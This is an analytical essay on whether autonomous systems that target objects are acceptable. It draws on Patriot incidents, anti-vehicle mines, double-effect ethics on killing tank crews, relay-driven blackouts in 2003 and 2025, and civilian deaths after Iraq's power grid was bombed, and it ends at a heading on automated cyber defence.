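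An explosion in Bahrain on 9 March, which damaged homes and injured 32 civilians, including children, is harder to classify. The US military said an Iranian drone had struck the neighbourhood. Twelve days later, as Landay, Pell and El Dahan (2026) reported for Reuters, Bahrain's government acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved, but said it had intercepted a drone. *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, 2026) concluded with moderate to high confidence that an American-operated Patriot interceptor was passing over the area when the explosion occurred, and noted the absence of any debris from an Iranian drone. If there was a drone, the injuries resulted from stopping it, but if there was none, they resemble the loss of the F-18, where Patriot fired at a missile that did not exist.

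Far more interceptions take place over Ukraine. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 4,455 propeller-driven attack drones and decoys and 2,688 jet-powered ones among the targets. Aircraft, missile units, mobile gun crews, drone operators and jamming all contributed, so many of these interceptions involved a person aiming at a particular target. Even so, if falling wreckage from one interception in a thousand killed one person on the ground, 8,000 interceptions a month would kill eight people.

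### What makes these weapons acceptable

Most of the weapons described so far share other features besides targeting objects. The ICRC observes that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. They mostly use them where no civilians are present, or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, operators supervise almost all of them in real time, and the best-known guns and interceptors are defensive.

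Someone who accepts the Phalanx could therefore be responding to any of these conditions. To find out which of them matters, it helps to look at weapons that lack some of them:

| Weapon | Selects objects | Civilians usually absent | Live supervision | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Yes | Yes, on the open sea | Yes | Yes |
| Patriot defending a city | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| CAPTOR | Yes | Mostly | No | Sometimes |
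| Harpy | Yes | Depends on where the radar is | No | No |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Yes | Often not | No | Often |

Anti-vehicle mines are the most useful comparison, because they are designed to hit objects but often lack the other safeguards. The ICRC treats mines in general as the exception to normal practice, and says that armies have used them much less restrictively, with "unacceptable humanitarian consequences". In the late 2010s, the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute mapped accidents with anti-vehicle mines and counted several hundred people killed or injured in a typical year, many of them civilians. In peacetime the victims are often travelling by bus, tractor or truck on uncleared roads. Nobody decided to attack these passengers, although someone decided to lay each mine, perhaps many years earlier.

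The accidents with Patriot, the Phalanx and the South African gun killed 13 people in total over several decades. Comparing that toll with the deaths from mines shows that selecting objects as targets gives civilians little protection when a weapon stays active for years on a road they use. The comparison isn't a fair measure of how dangerous each weapon is, since there are vastly more mines than Patriot batteries.

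Human supervision, along with the crew's ability to switch the system off when the danger has passed, may better explain why Patriot batteries are less controversial than anti-vehicle mines. Defensive use doesn't explain it, because armies often lay the mines to defend a position. The absence of civilians doesn't explain it either, because governments run Patriot batteries over crowded cities. If supervision is what reassures people, they should be worried by the events of 2003, when the Tornado's crew died even though Patriot operators were watching the screen and made the decision to fire themselves.

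The type of target still matters in law, since the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. In his slides, Canning uses this contrast as evidence for his proposal and attributes the greater controversy over anti-personnel mines to "targeting the archer". But on the same slide he says that the essential problem with anti-personnel mines is that they remain lethal for decades. Anti-vehicle mines can also remain lethal for decades, so persistence can't explain why governments banned only anti-personnel mines. The number of people who might step on an anti-personnel mine explains part of the difference, and an objection to weapons that people set off may explain the rest.

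American policy also supports this conclusion, because the 2012 directive's exception for human targets gave some independent weight to the type of target. It supports the comparative version of the argument more than the threshold version, because the weapons that officials were willing to exempt also had the other safeguards.

These safeguards are becoming less common. The ICRC reports growing military interest in swarms, in a wider range of targets and situations, and in offensive autonomous weapons such as loitering munitions. One reason is jamming, which cuts the links between operators and their machines. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) describes this happening in eastern Ukraine and predicts that the side that waits for human approval will lose.

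If a pilot picks out a particular truck and the drone flies the last stretch by itself after jamming cuts the signal, a person has still chosen the target. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes drones that merely lock on in this way, but it covers a drone that flies behind enemy lines and chooses a truck by itself. Such a drone still selects only objects, but it is mobile and offensive, it may be operating among civilian traffic, and jamming has left the operator unable to call off the strike.

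ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by an American advocacy group, argues that autonomy is most useful in the conditions where current AI is most fragile and a human fail-safe is hardest to provide. It recommends that Congress set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. A person may be unable to approve a truck-hunting drone's strikes during the flight, so most of the protection would have to come from limits that its users set before launch, such as a small search area and a short flight. An anti-vehicle mine usually has no operator watching it and stays active for a long time. A drone that flies for twenty minutes over a closed military road is at least active only briefly, but one that patrols a busy highway all day is much closer to the mine.

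## Destroying a vehicle with people inside

A drone that finds and attacks trucks on a closed military road may kill a driver with every strike, even if it never hits the wrong truck. Such a strike is object-directed because the drone selected a truck. But anyone who objects to machines killing people will want to know whether it matters that nobody aimed at the driver.

*The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) describes two ways of using Brimstone, an existing British missile that aircraft fire at ground targets. In one mode, a person marks the vehicle with a laser. In the other, the missile carries data about an area and the armoured vehicles to look for there, and finds and strikes one without further instructions. An officer who uses the second mode expects to destroy a tank and knows that the three or four people inside will probably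 die.

### Intended and foreseen deaths

The usual argument that this officer did not aim at the crew relies on the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but does not intend, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally. Philippa Foot (1967) explains in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* that people intend their ends and the means they choose, and merely foresee the other effects they expect.

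Foot compares the driver of a runaway tram with a judge. The driver can only steer from a track where five men are working onto one where a single man is working. The judge can save five hostages from a mob by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each would kill one person to save five, but most people would accept only the driver's choice. Under the doctrine of double effect, the difference is that the judge needs the man to die, while the driver would be glad if the man on the track escaped.

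Double effect does not excuse every unintended death. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They did not want to kill their customers, but they were still murderers, because making a living is not a good enough reason to cause deaths one foresees.

In war, the doctrine of double effect mostly concerns civilians. Traditional just war theory allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers intentionally, so a human gunner doesn't need the doctrine to justify firing at a tank. Canning and others who would let machines attack tanks but not soldiers do need it.

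The tram example gives them some support. If the crew climb out before the missile arrives, it will hit the empty tank, whereas a machine that targets soldiers would follow them. But Foot warns that the cases in examples like this differ in certainty as well as intention, since the man on the track has some chance of escaping and the judge's victim has none. A tank crew who don't know that a missile is coming also have little chance of escaping.

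### How close is too close

Foot also raised what philosophers now call the closeness problem. In her example, a man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the explorers behind him will drown in rising water, and they have a stick of dynamite. They might say they want only to blast him out of the opening, and that his death is a side effect. Foot thinks defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse because blowing a man up is too close to killing him, but she points out that they would struggle to define "too close".

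The officer's excuse is better than the explorers' because a tank is separate from its crew, and an attacker can destroy it without killing them. But a warhead that explodes inside a small steel compartment will probably kill whoever is there. Death is less certain on a warship. When an Exocet missile hit HMS *Sheffield* in 1982, the ship was lost, but only 20 of the roughly 280 people on board died. If closeness depends on how likely death is, the tank crew's deaths are much closer to the attacker's aim than any particular sailor's death.

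Jonathan Bennett's *Morality and Consequences* (1980) made the problem harder. The standard example of intended killing is a terror bomber who kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. Bennett pointed out that the plan would work just as well if the civilians only seemed dead until the war was over. Strictly speaking, then, even the terror bomber does not intend their deaths.

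Bennett's argument makes it hard to distinguish attacks on tanks from attacks on soldiers by what the attacker intends. An officer who fires at a tank needs it to stop working but doesn't need the crew to die. A commander who deploys a robot to shoot infantrymen doesn't strictly need them to die either, as long as they stop fighting. Neither attacker intends to kill anyone if people intend only what their plans strictly require, but both probably do if intention also covers anything very close to the aim.

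In 1989, Warren Quinn proposed fixing this problem by asking whether the attacker intends to involve the victims in something because doing so serves the attacker's purpose, instead of whether the attacker intends their deaths. The terror bomber does intend to involve them in this way, because the plan works only if the bombs hit people. A bomber who attacks a munitions factory does not, because hitting the people who live next door does nothing to stop production. Quinn thought the terror bomber's way of harming people was harder to justify.

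This test separates the robot that shoots infantrymen from some attacks on tanks. A mine that breaks a tank's track stops the tank whether or not the crew are hurt, so injuring them contributes nothing. A shaped charge, the usual anti-tank warhead, drives a jet of metal through the armour. The jet may stop the tank by wrecking the engine, setting off the ammunition or killing the crew. If the designers were counting on killing the crew, those deaths are part of how the weapon works.

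| When a death counts as intended | Infantryman shot by a robot | Tank crew | Warship's crew | Uncrewed drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it is very close to the aim | Yes | Probably | Less clearly | Nobody on board |
| Only when the plan strictly requires it | No | No | No | Nobody on board |
| When hitting the person serves the plan (Quinn's test, adapted) | Yes | Depends on how the weapon stops the tank | Usually not, if the weapon sinks the ship by flooding it | Nobody on board |

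The attacker's reasons matter too. An army that knows its enemy is short of trained crews may attack tanks mainly to kill the people inside. The missile and its target profile would be the same as before, but under Quinn's test the attack would be much more like shooting infantrymen. So a rule based only on what a weapon selects doesn't account for whether its user is trying to kill people.

### The bow, the arrow and the archer

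Canning claims that his precedents spare the archer. This is plainly true of a Patriot battery that intercepts a ballistic missile, since the people who launched the missile may be hundreds of kilometres away. It is much less convincing for the Tomahawk anti-ship missile and the CAPTOR mine, because their targets have crews, and a submarine's crew can't leave it the way an archer can put down a bow.

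Canning answers that the machine could give the same warning he proposed for a soldier with a rifle, using a long-range loudspeaker. It might then drive people away with Active Denial, a beam that heats the skin painfully.

Soldiers have sometimes had a real choice between leaving a weapon and dying with it. During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft dropped leaflets urging Iraqi soldiers to get away from their equipment before it was bombed. Many of the tanks were dug into the desert, the bombing went on for weeks, and the Americans controlled the air, so they lost little by giving a warning. A soldier who believed the leaflet could sleep some distance from his tank.

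Crews have much less time in a moving battle. Suppose a drone flying at 50 metres a second gives its warning from 1.5 kilometres away. The crew have 30 seconds, which may be enough to get out of a tank if nobody is hurt and the hatches open. They could instead use the time to shoot at the drone or drive under cover. A pilot might manage to eject, but hundreds of sailors couldn't abandon a warship in 30 seconds, and a submerged submarine's crew would have nowhere to go.

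According to the slides, the machine should also shoot "faster and straighter than a human" and stay inside the enemy's "OODA loop" (the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting), which means acting before the enemy can respond. A machine can't do that and also give the enemy time to consider an offer, so a commander would have to decide which mattered more, and in a close fight would probably choose speed.

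A warning helps the crew only if they can also leave safely. The law of war protects shipwrecked sailors and aircrew who parachute from an aircraft in distress, but soldiers who run from a tank remain lawful targets unless they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. Nearby infantry could shoot them as they climb out, and their own army may punish them for abandoning the tank.

Governments dealt with a similar problem at sea. The 1936 London Submarine Protocol prohibited submarines from sinking a merchant ship before its passengers and crew were in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. Submarine commanders on both sides largely abandoned this rule in the Second World War because following it meant surfacing and waiting beside ships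 that might be armed or call for help by radio.

When the crew can really choose whether to leave, warning them reduces deaths and also treats them as people who can understand a reason and act on it, which is close to what Nagel asked of soldiers. But crew members haven't agreed to die if they stay because they didn't understand the warning or because their commander would shoot them for leaving.

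Article 36 has a related objection to clearing people out of an area so that an autonomous weapon can operate there. Anyone who remains may be expected to prove that they are not a target, although the law puts the burden on the attacker. A warning to vehicles could have the same effect. A farmer's tractor does not become a military vehicle if he ignores a loudspeaker warning in a language he doesn't understand.

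### Where the proposed limits fall

Amoroso and Tamburrini draw their line between Brimstone and Iron Dome, the Israeli system that intercepts rockets. They use a scale of human control devised by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses one.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
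4. A program selects the target and a person has limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow the fifth level for Iron Dome if officers set the defended area in advance. They expect the system to have no destabilising effects, it doesn't target people, and nobody could make a real decision in the fraction of a second available. They require the fourth level for Brimstone, so someone must be able to call off the attack after launch if the situation changes. Both weapons select objects, but Amoroso and Tamburrini give priority to duties to people, and they count Brimstone as a use of lethal force.

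This is more sensible than treating all objects alike, though the veto may be hard to provide. Fire-and-forget missiles are designed so that nobody has to guide them after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini also consider a veto illusory if the operator has no time to use it. A missile without a link to its operator, or with only a few seconds to fly, would not meet their condition.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would also restrict active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle and may have to do so on a crowded street. When bystanders are at risk, they would switch off full autonomy and let the crew veto each shot, even though the target is only a rocket.

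The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) draws the line elsewhere, proposing a ban on weapons with target profiles that represent people, even under meaningful human control. The campaign would not necessarily ban weapons that attack vehicles with people inside, but would require meaningful human control over them. Under these rules, a weapon could legally kill three soldiers in a tank, but a weapon designed to find the same soldiers after they climbed out would be banned.

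That is a strange result if the purpose is to protect soldiers from being killed by machines. It makes more sense as a rule about identification, because soldiers who have left their tank may be surrendering. The campaign also had a practical reason for the distinction. Few armed forces were using sensor-based weapons against people without a human decision, so banning this would have required little change, whereas a ban on autonomous attacks on vehicles would have affected weapons that armies already owned.

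Some armed forces have wanted to leave attacks on vehicles out of concerns about autonomous weapons. Article 36 reports that a German army position paper of October 2019 raised particular concerns about autonomous weapons meant for use against people, but excluded those intended mainly for use against objects, including tanks and ships. Article 36 calls this view too narrow.

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) is more cautious about vehicles. It says the type of target may be the most important feature of the situation, and that ethical concerns are most acute when a weapon targets people directly. But it acknowledges that attacks on vehicles, ships and aircraft kill the people inside. It concludes that ethical concerns might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons and even limit anti-materiel ones, depending on the danger to human life.

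The ICRC is also worried about intention, but for almost the opposite reason to defenders of double effect, who count it in the officer's favour that the officer had no intention of killing the crew. The user of an autonomous weapon may specify a type of armoured vehicle, an area and a period, but not a particular vehicle. The ICRC reports the argument that such a user isn't applying their intent to each attack, and it sees a problem in nobody having formed an intention about the specific tank and the people inside it.

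These two views are compatible. An officer can attack a tank without intending to kill its crew and still owe the crew a decision about whether the attack is justified. If so, the crew might complain either that the officer meant to kill them or that nobody decided whether the attack was justified, and saying "we aimed at the tank" answers only the first complaint.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by SIPRI and the ICRC, considers a strict view that requires a person to reason about every use of force. This would generally rule out autonomous weapons wherever they endanger people or their property, perhaps with an exception for uninhabited military targets such as missiles, rockets and drones. The report presents this as an implication of the strict view, not as a proposed rule. On this view, the main division is between crewed and uncrewed targets, so a crewed tank belongs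 in the same category as a soldier.

One of its reasons applies equally to tanks and soldiers. The law permits many attacks that it doesn't require, so a person may hold fire out of mercy. For example, a gunner might let a damaged tank retreat from a battle that is already won. An autonomous weapon will strike if the tank matches its target profile, unless somebody is watching and has time to stop it.

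Lundgren and Wood are the most comfortable with attacks on crewed vehicles. In a brief passage of a paper about definitions, they write that targeting platforms, such as vehicles and ships, "greatly alters (and simplifies)" the moral and legal considerations, even if the weapon is lethal by design. This is persuasive about identifying targets. But if a weapon is lethal by design because it stops the vehicle by killing the crew, then under Quinn's test the crew are in much the same position as infantrymen under fire, and targeting the platform simplifies the ethics less than the engineering.

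### What a crew changes

Tanks are easier to identify than soldiers, which is still a good reason to treat them differently. But a tank's crew may try to surrender by opening the hatches and waving a white cloth, a signal the weapon may not have been designed to recognise.

The argument about repair largely fails when people are inside the vehicle. Suppose a weapon wrongly strikes a truck with four people in it. At the earlier example's figure of $9 million per expected death, the loss is $36 million, not counting the truck. Wrongly destroying a $36,000 uncrewed drone costs a thousandth as much. If the delay from asking a human is equally harmful in both cases, skipping the check for trucks is as justified as skipping it for drones only if the check would prevent one-thousandth as many mistakes with trucks.

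This calculation counts only mistakes, so it leaves out the crew of a correctly identified enemy tank. Anyone who thinks a person should approve that strike too needs another reason, such as mercy or dignity. Dignity gives little reason to treat the crew differently from soldiers on foot, because if it is wrong for soldiers to die without anyone deciding that they should, it is wrong in both cases.

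Distinguishing crewed from uncrewed vehicles would fit these concerns better than distinguishing people from objects, but it would be harder for a weapon to do. A small quadcopter can't carry a pilot, but an armoured vehicle that can operate with or without a crew may look the same from outside either way. A weapon could identify such a vehicle perfectly and still not detect whether anyone was inside.

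## Power grids and other systems that people depend on

No one is inside a transformer when a machine disconnects or destroys it, but people hundreds of kilometres away may depend on it for clean water and medical care. For about a century, engineers have let machines disconnect parts of electricity grids without human approval. Researchers have also estimated how many people died when large grids failed.

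### How a relay disconnects a line

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line. If the line touches a tree, the current surges and the voltage drops. The relay then opens circuit breakers, sometimes in less than a tenth of a second, to disconnect, or "trip", the line before the current damages equipment. Engineers choose the settings, but nobody approves each disconnection. The relay therefore acts autonomously on an object, which usually belongs to the company that installed the relay.

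The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the most common type of line relay. It divides voltage by current to calculate the line's apparent impedance, *Z* = *V* / *I*, and treats a low value as a sign of a short circuit. Each relay has three settings:

- Zone 1 covers 80% of the line and trips it immediately.
- Zone 2 covers the whole line and slightly more, and trips it after a short delay.
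- Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line and waits one or two seconds, as a backup in case equipment nearer the fault fails.

But a heavy load also lowers *Z*. Suppose nearby lines fail, so that the current on a healthy line doubles and its voltage falls to 80% of normal. *Z* falls to 0.8 / 2, or 40% of its normal value, although there is no short circuit. Heavy loads are especially likely to trigger Zone 3 by mistake because engineers set it to respond to distant faults, which lower *Z* less than nearby ones do.

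### The blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in northern Ohio failed one after another, mainly because the local utility, FirstEnergy, had let trees grow too close to them. The alarm system in FirstEnergy's control room had also failed, so operators were slow to understand what was happening. The remaining lines carried more and more of the load.

At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay tripped a major line called Sammis-Star. The line had a very high current and a low voltage, but no fault. The Task Force concluded that the relay "operated as it was designed to do". The trip was still a false positive, because the relay had treated an overload as a short circuit.

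Another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 settings, or on zone 2 settings that worked like them, in less than five minutes. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout affected about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario, and parts of the United States had no power for four days.

Each disconnection protected a line but shifted its load onto others, which made the next disconnection more likely. If each disconnection causes half a further one on average, one initial disconnection leads to two in total, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If each causes 0.9 of a further one, the total is ten. At one or more, the cascade may not stop until it runs out of connected lines. Real grids are less regular, but the total still depends on how disconnections affect one another, so testing one relay by itself can't show how much damage a thousand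 might do together.

Slower relays might have limited the blackout. One overloaded line in Ohio carried 160% to 180% of its normal load for 20 minutes before it tripped. The Task Force thought other lines could have lasted 20 to 30 minutes if the relays had not acted so quickly, which might have given operators time to cut off some customers and keep power on for the rest. It concluded that these relays did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded it. However, the operators had not used the hour between the first major line failure and the loss of Sammis-Star, so more time would have helped only if somebody had understood the problem.

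Other automatic equipment limited the damage. Load-shedding systems disconnect some customers when there is too little generation for everyone. These systems helped most of New England keep its power after it separated from the failing grid. The investigators' modelling suggested that similar equipment in north-east Ohio, triggered by low voltage, might have reduced or prevented the overloads that spread the blackout.

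### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 because voltage rose too high. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between electrical equipment without doing useful work. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When a generator disconnects to protect itself from high voltage, that absorption stops, so the voltage rises further and other generators disconnect too.

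This happened in about half a minute. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), which the association of European grid operators published, except for the last, which comes from the trade publication Digital Substation:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
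| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | Full blackout |

Spain allowed voltage on its main 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, which left little or no margin above Spain's limit. Some disconnections may have been incorrect even under the existing rules. The expert panel found that many protection settings differed from the legal requirements or did not suit the grid's needs.

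Human control was also too slow. Grid operators can lower voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain, staff had to switch these manually. They had disconnected some earlier that day, when oscillations in the grid had pushed voltage down. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, disputed how much this mattered. It maintained that its reactors had worked correctly and could not make up for generators that failed to control voltage as the regulations required. Both accounts could be true, since a working reactor is of no use if nobody can switch it on in time. The expert panel found no single cause and did not assign legal responsibility.

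Automatic load-shedding had helped New England, but it could not prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal. It is a remedy for too little generation, and the problem there was too much voltage. Disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further because it reduces the load on the lines.

### How many people die in a blackout

City officials attributed six deaths in New York to the 2003 blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide poisoning, according to ABC7 New York. Anderson and Bell later estimated in *Lights Out* that about 90 more people died than would normally have.

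They built a statistical model of daily deaths in the city from 1987 to 2005, taking account of the weather, the day of the week, the season and long-term trends. They then added a variable *B*, equal to 1 on the days of the blackout and 0 on all others. In simplified form, the model is:

expected deaths = usual deaths on a similar day × e^(β*B*)

Deaths from causes other than accidents rose by an estimated 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 41%. Accidental deaths rose by an estimated 122%, but with a much wider interval of 28% to 287%. Overall, deaths rose by an estimated 28%, or 90 deaths, which implies that about 320 people would have died over those two days anyway.

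This method can't identify who died because of the blackout, and anything else unusual about those two days could distort the result. But Anderson and Bell found evidence that the blackout didn't only hasten the deaths of people who would have died within days. If it had, deaths should have fallen below normal afterwards, but they stayed slightly high for the rest of August.

*Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists the likely causes researchers have suggested, including the strain of climbing stairs when lifts stopped, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. The blackout also stopped the pumps that supply drinking water in buildings with more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*.

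The evidence from the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout is less clear. Officials reported seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared actual deaths with the number their model predicted without a blackout. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain (95% interval 28 to 300) on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, mostly among women aged 85 and over. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had earlier estimated 147, but their interval of −35 to 330 was compatible with no increase.

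Over the whole week, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in deaths in Spain. This may be because some very frail people died only a few days early, though random variation over a longer period could also hide a real effect. In Portugal, they found no clear increase even in the first three days. One explanation they suggest is that the two countries organise care for the elderly differently, including backup power. If so, the number of deaths caused by disconnecting a line depends partly on whether care homes have working generators.

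### The bombing of Iraq's power stations

Water pumps and sewage works can restart undamaged after a ten-hour blackout, but if an attacker destroys the power stations, the pumps may have no reliable power for months.

During the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition bombed Iraq's electricity system. Planners put power stations on target lists, commanders approved the attacks, and aircrews and missile crews carried them out. The case shows how much harm may follow from an attack on equipment even when people have approved every target. Because people made these decisions, it can't show that autonomy makes such attacks worse.

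Without electricity, waterworks can't pump or purify enough water. Sewage plants stop, and untreated sewage flows into rivers that people drink from. Diarrhoea and other infections spread, and hospitals without reliable power and refrigeration are less able to treat them. CESR's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991), the report of an international study team, warned that thousands of children would die unless Iraq quickly obtained food, medicine, and spare parts for power generation, water purification and sewage treatment.

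Members of an international health team independent of the Iraqi authorities tried to measure the effect on children. *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio and colleagues, 1992) describes their survey of 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households across the country. Interviewers asked women aged 15 to 49 for the birth and death dates of all their children born since 1985. Of 16,076 children, 768 had died by the end of August 1991. Mortality was 3.2 times as high after the war began as before. From this, Ascherio and colleagues estimated more than 46,900 excess deaths of children under five between January and August.

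| Group | Mortality after the war began, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Under 1 month old | 1.8 times |
| 1 to 11 months old | 4.1 times |
| 1 to 4 years old | 3.8 times |
| Northern Iraq | 5.3 times |
| Southern Iraq | 3.4 times |
| Central Iraq | 1.9 times |
| Baghdad | 1.7 times |

The differences by age fit an increase in infection and malnutrition, since deaths in the first month depend more on the pregnancy and birth. But the differences by region suggest that bombing was far from the only cause. The coalition bombed Baghdad's electricity supply too, yet mortality rose much more in the north and south, where the government was fighting uprisings.

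Sanctions were another cause. The UN imposed them in August 1990, when Iraq imported about 70% of its food, so shortages and malnutrition had been growing for five months when the bombing began. If Baghdad's increase were typical of what bombing and sanctions did without the uprisings, the two together would account for about a third of the national increase (0.7 out of 2.2). This estimate is rough because repairs and medical care may have been better in the capital.

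It may not be possible to divide the remaining deaths between bombing and sanctions. Suppose bombing destroys a water pump's power supply. Engineers could repair it in two weeks with an imported part, but sanctions delay the part for six months. A child who dies of dysentery in the fourth month would probably have lived if either the bombing or the sanctions had not happened. Counting the death under both causes would count it twice, and choosing only one would be arbitrary.

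Researchers also disagree about whether child mortality rose sharply. Blacker, Jones and Ali (2003) used household surveys that UNICEF conducted in 1999 and reported in *Annual mortality rates and excess deaths of children under five in Iraq* that child deaths rose from about 63 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 118 in 1991. A working group set up for a UN inquiry relied more on Iraq's 1997 census and put the rise in the early 1990s at only about 10%. In *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990*, Dyson (2006) defended both the 1991 and 1999 surveys and thought the working group was probably wrong.

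Dyson then changed his mind, reporting in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (2009) that two more surveys showed no sharp rise in the early 1990s. He and the demographer Valeria Cetorelli later argued that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the 1999 figures to turn opinion against sanctions. LSE (2017), the university where they worked, summarised this as a "masterful fraud".

That accusation doesn't apply to the independent team of 1991. Their result could also be compatible with later surveys if the increase was brief. In a survey that averaged mortality over five years, eight months at 3.2 times the normal rate would raise the average by only about 29%, since (52 + 8 × 3.2) / 60 is about 1.29. A large increase in child deaths in 1991 is therefore still plausible, but its size is uncertain, and it would be wrong to cite 46,900 as the number of children killed by the bombing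 of the grid.

### Which indirect deaths the law counts

The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. According to the ICRC, the expected harm includes reverberating effects. The attack must be a cause of the harm, and people must be able to reasonably foresee it when they plan the attack, decide on it or activate the weapon. There is no fixed limit on time or distance. If an attacker could foresee that bombing a power station would contaminate a city's water, a child's death from dysentery three months later counts.

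The test depends on what an attacker could reasonably have known beforehand, not on what happened. After Iraq, it is hard to argue that disease is an unforeseeable result of destroying a country's electricity supply. An attacker who knows that sanctions will delay repairs should also count the effects of a longer blackout. But the law only requires attackers to weigh foreseeable deaths against the military advantage, so an attack may still be lawful if that advantage is great enough.

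Governments disagree about how to measure that advantage. Several, including Germany and the United Kingdom, assess it for the whole attack instead of strike by strike. The ICRC accepts this for coordinated strikes, but only if the attack is a finite event with defined limits. This matters for grids because destroying one substation may achieve almost nothing, while destroying ten may disable an air-defence network and a city's hospitals.

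An autonomous weapon makes the harm harder to estimate, because its user doesn't know exactly which objects it will strike, or when. Suppose a weapon can attack any of ten substations, and a hospital can draw power from either of two of them. If the weapon destroys three at random, the probability that the hospital loses both is 8/120, or about 7%. If it destroys six, the probability is 70/210, or about 33%. Doubling the number of strikes makes the hospital's loss of power five times as likely. A person choosing the targets individually could keep the hospital supplied by leaving one of its two substations alone.

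A designer could program an autonomous weapon to spare the substation that supplies a hospital, but only if somebody knew which substation that was and the connections did not change. Engineers often reroute power after damage, so a substation that was safe to strike at first may be supplying the hospital after later strikes. The ICRC's proposed limits on strikes, area and duration would make these effects easier to foresee.

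Its proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would, unlike a ban on human targets alone, stop them from selecting a power station that supplies civilians, even if military use had made the station a lawful target.

### When automatic protection should wait for a person

Concern for the people who depend on the grid is also a reason to let a relay disconnect a short circuit without waiting for an operator's approval. A fault can wreck a large transformer before an operator has read the alarm, and a replacement may take more than a year to arrive. Many people could go without reliable power in the meantime.

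If a line can safely carry an overload for 20 minutes, the loss from asking a person first, *c*, is much smaller, and a mistaken disconnection may contribute to a blackout that affects millions. The Ohio relays acted within seconds even though there was time to wait. Spain relied on manual switching when there was almost no time. Both mistakes involved equipment, so knowing that the target was an object would not have helped engineers decide which task to automate.

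The company that owns a relay may also choose settings that protect its own line but put everyone else's supply at risk. Its estimate of *L*, the loss from a false positive, may include lost sales but not deaths in another state. The Task Force found that companies had not coordinated their protection settings to limit a cascade, and it recommended mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties for violations. Under such rules, regulators can require settings that take account of the people who would lose power, without approving each disconnection.

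Current rules on AI in infrastructure rely heavily on human oversight. The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating, and it requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can intervene or stop them. Guidance that American, Australian and other cybersecurity agencies published in December 2025 also advises infrastructure operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to prepare for the AI to fail.

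These rules suit an AI system that recommends which power stations to run tomorrow, because an engineer has hours to reject a bad plan. They offer less protection when a system controls voltage from second to second. In Spain, only 32 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation and the full blackout, so a stop button would have helped only someone who already knew what was wrong. For decisions that fast, people have to set the limits in advance and test how large numbers of controllers behave together, including when several receive the same misleading measurements. The AI Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover the simple relays that spread the 2003 blackout.

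## Automated cyber defence

Computer networks sometimes need protection within seconds, so security software often acts without human approval, for example by discarding a suspicious message or disconnecting a laptop from the network. These actions are object-directed because their targets are data and machines. How many people a mistake can hurt depends largely on how widely the action applies and how easily somebody can undo it.

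### Four defensive actions

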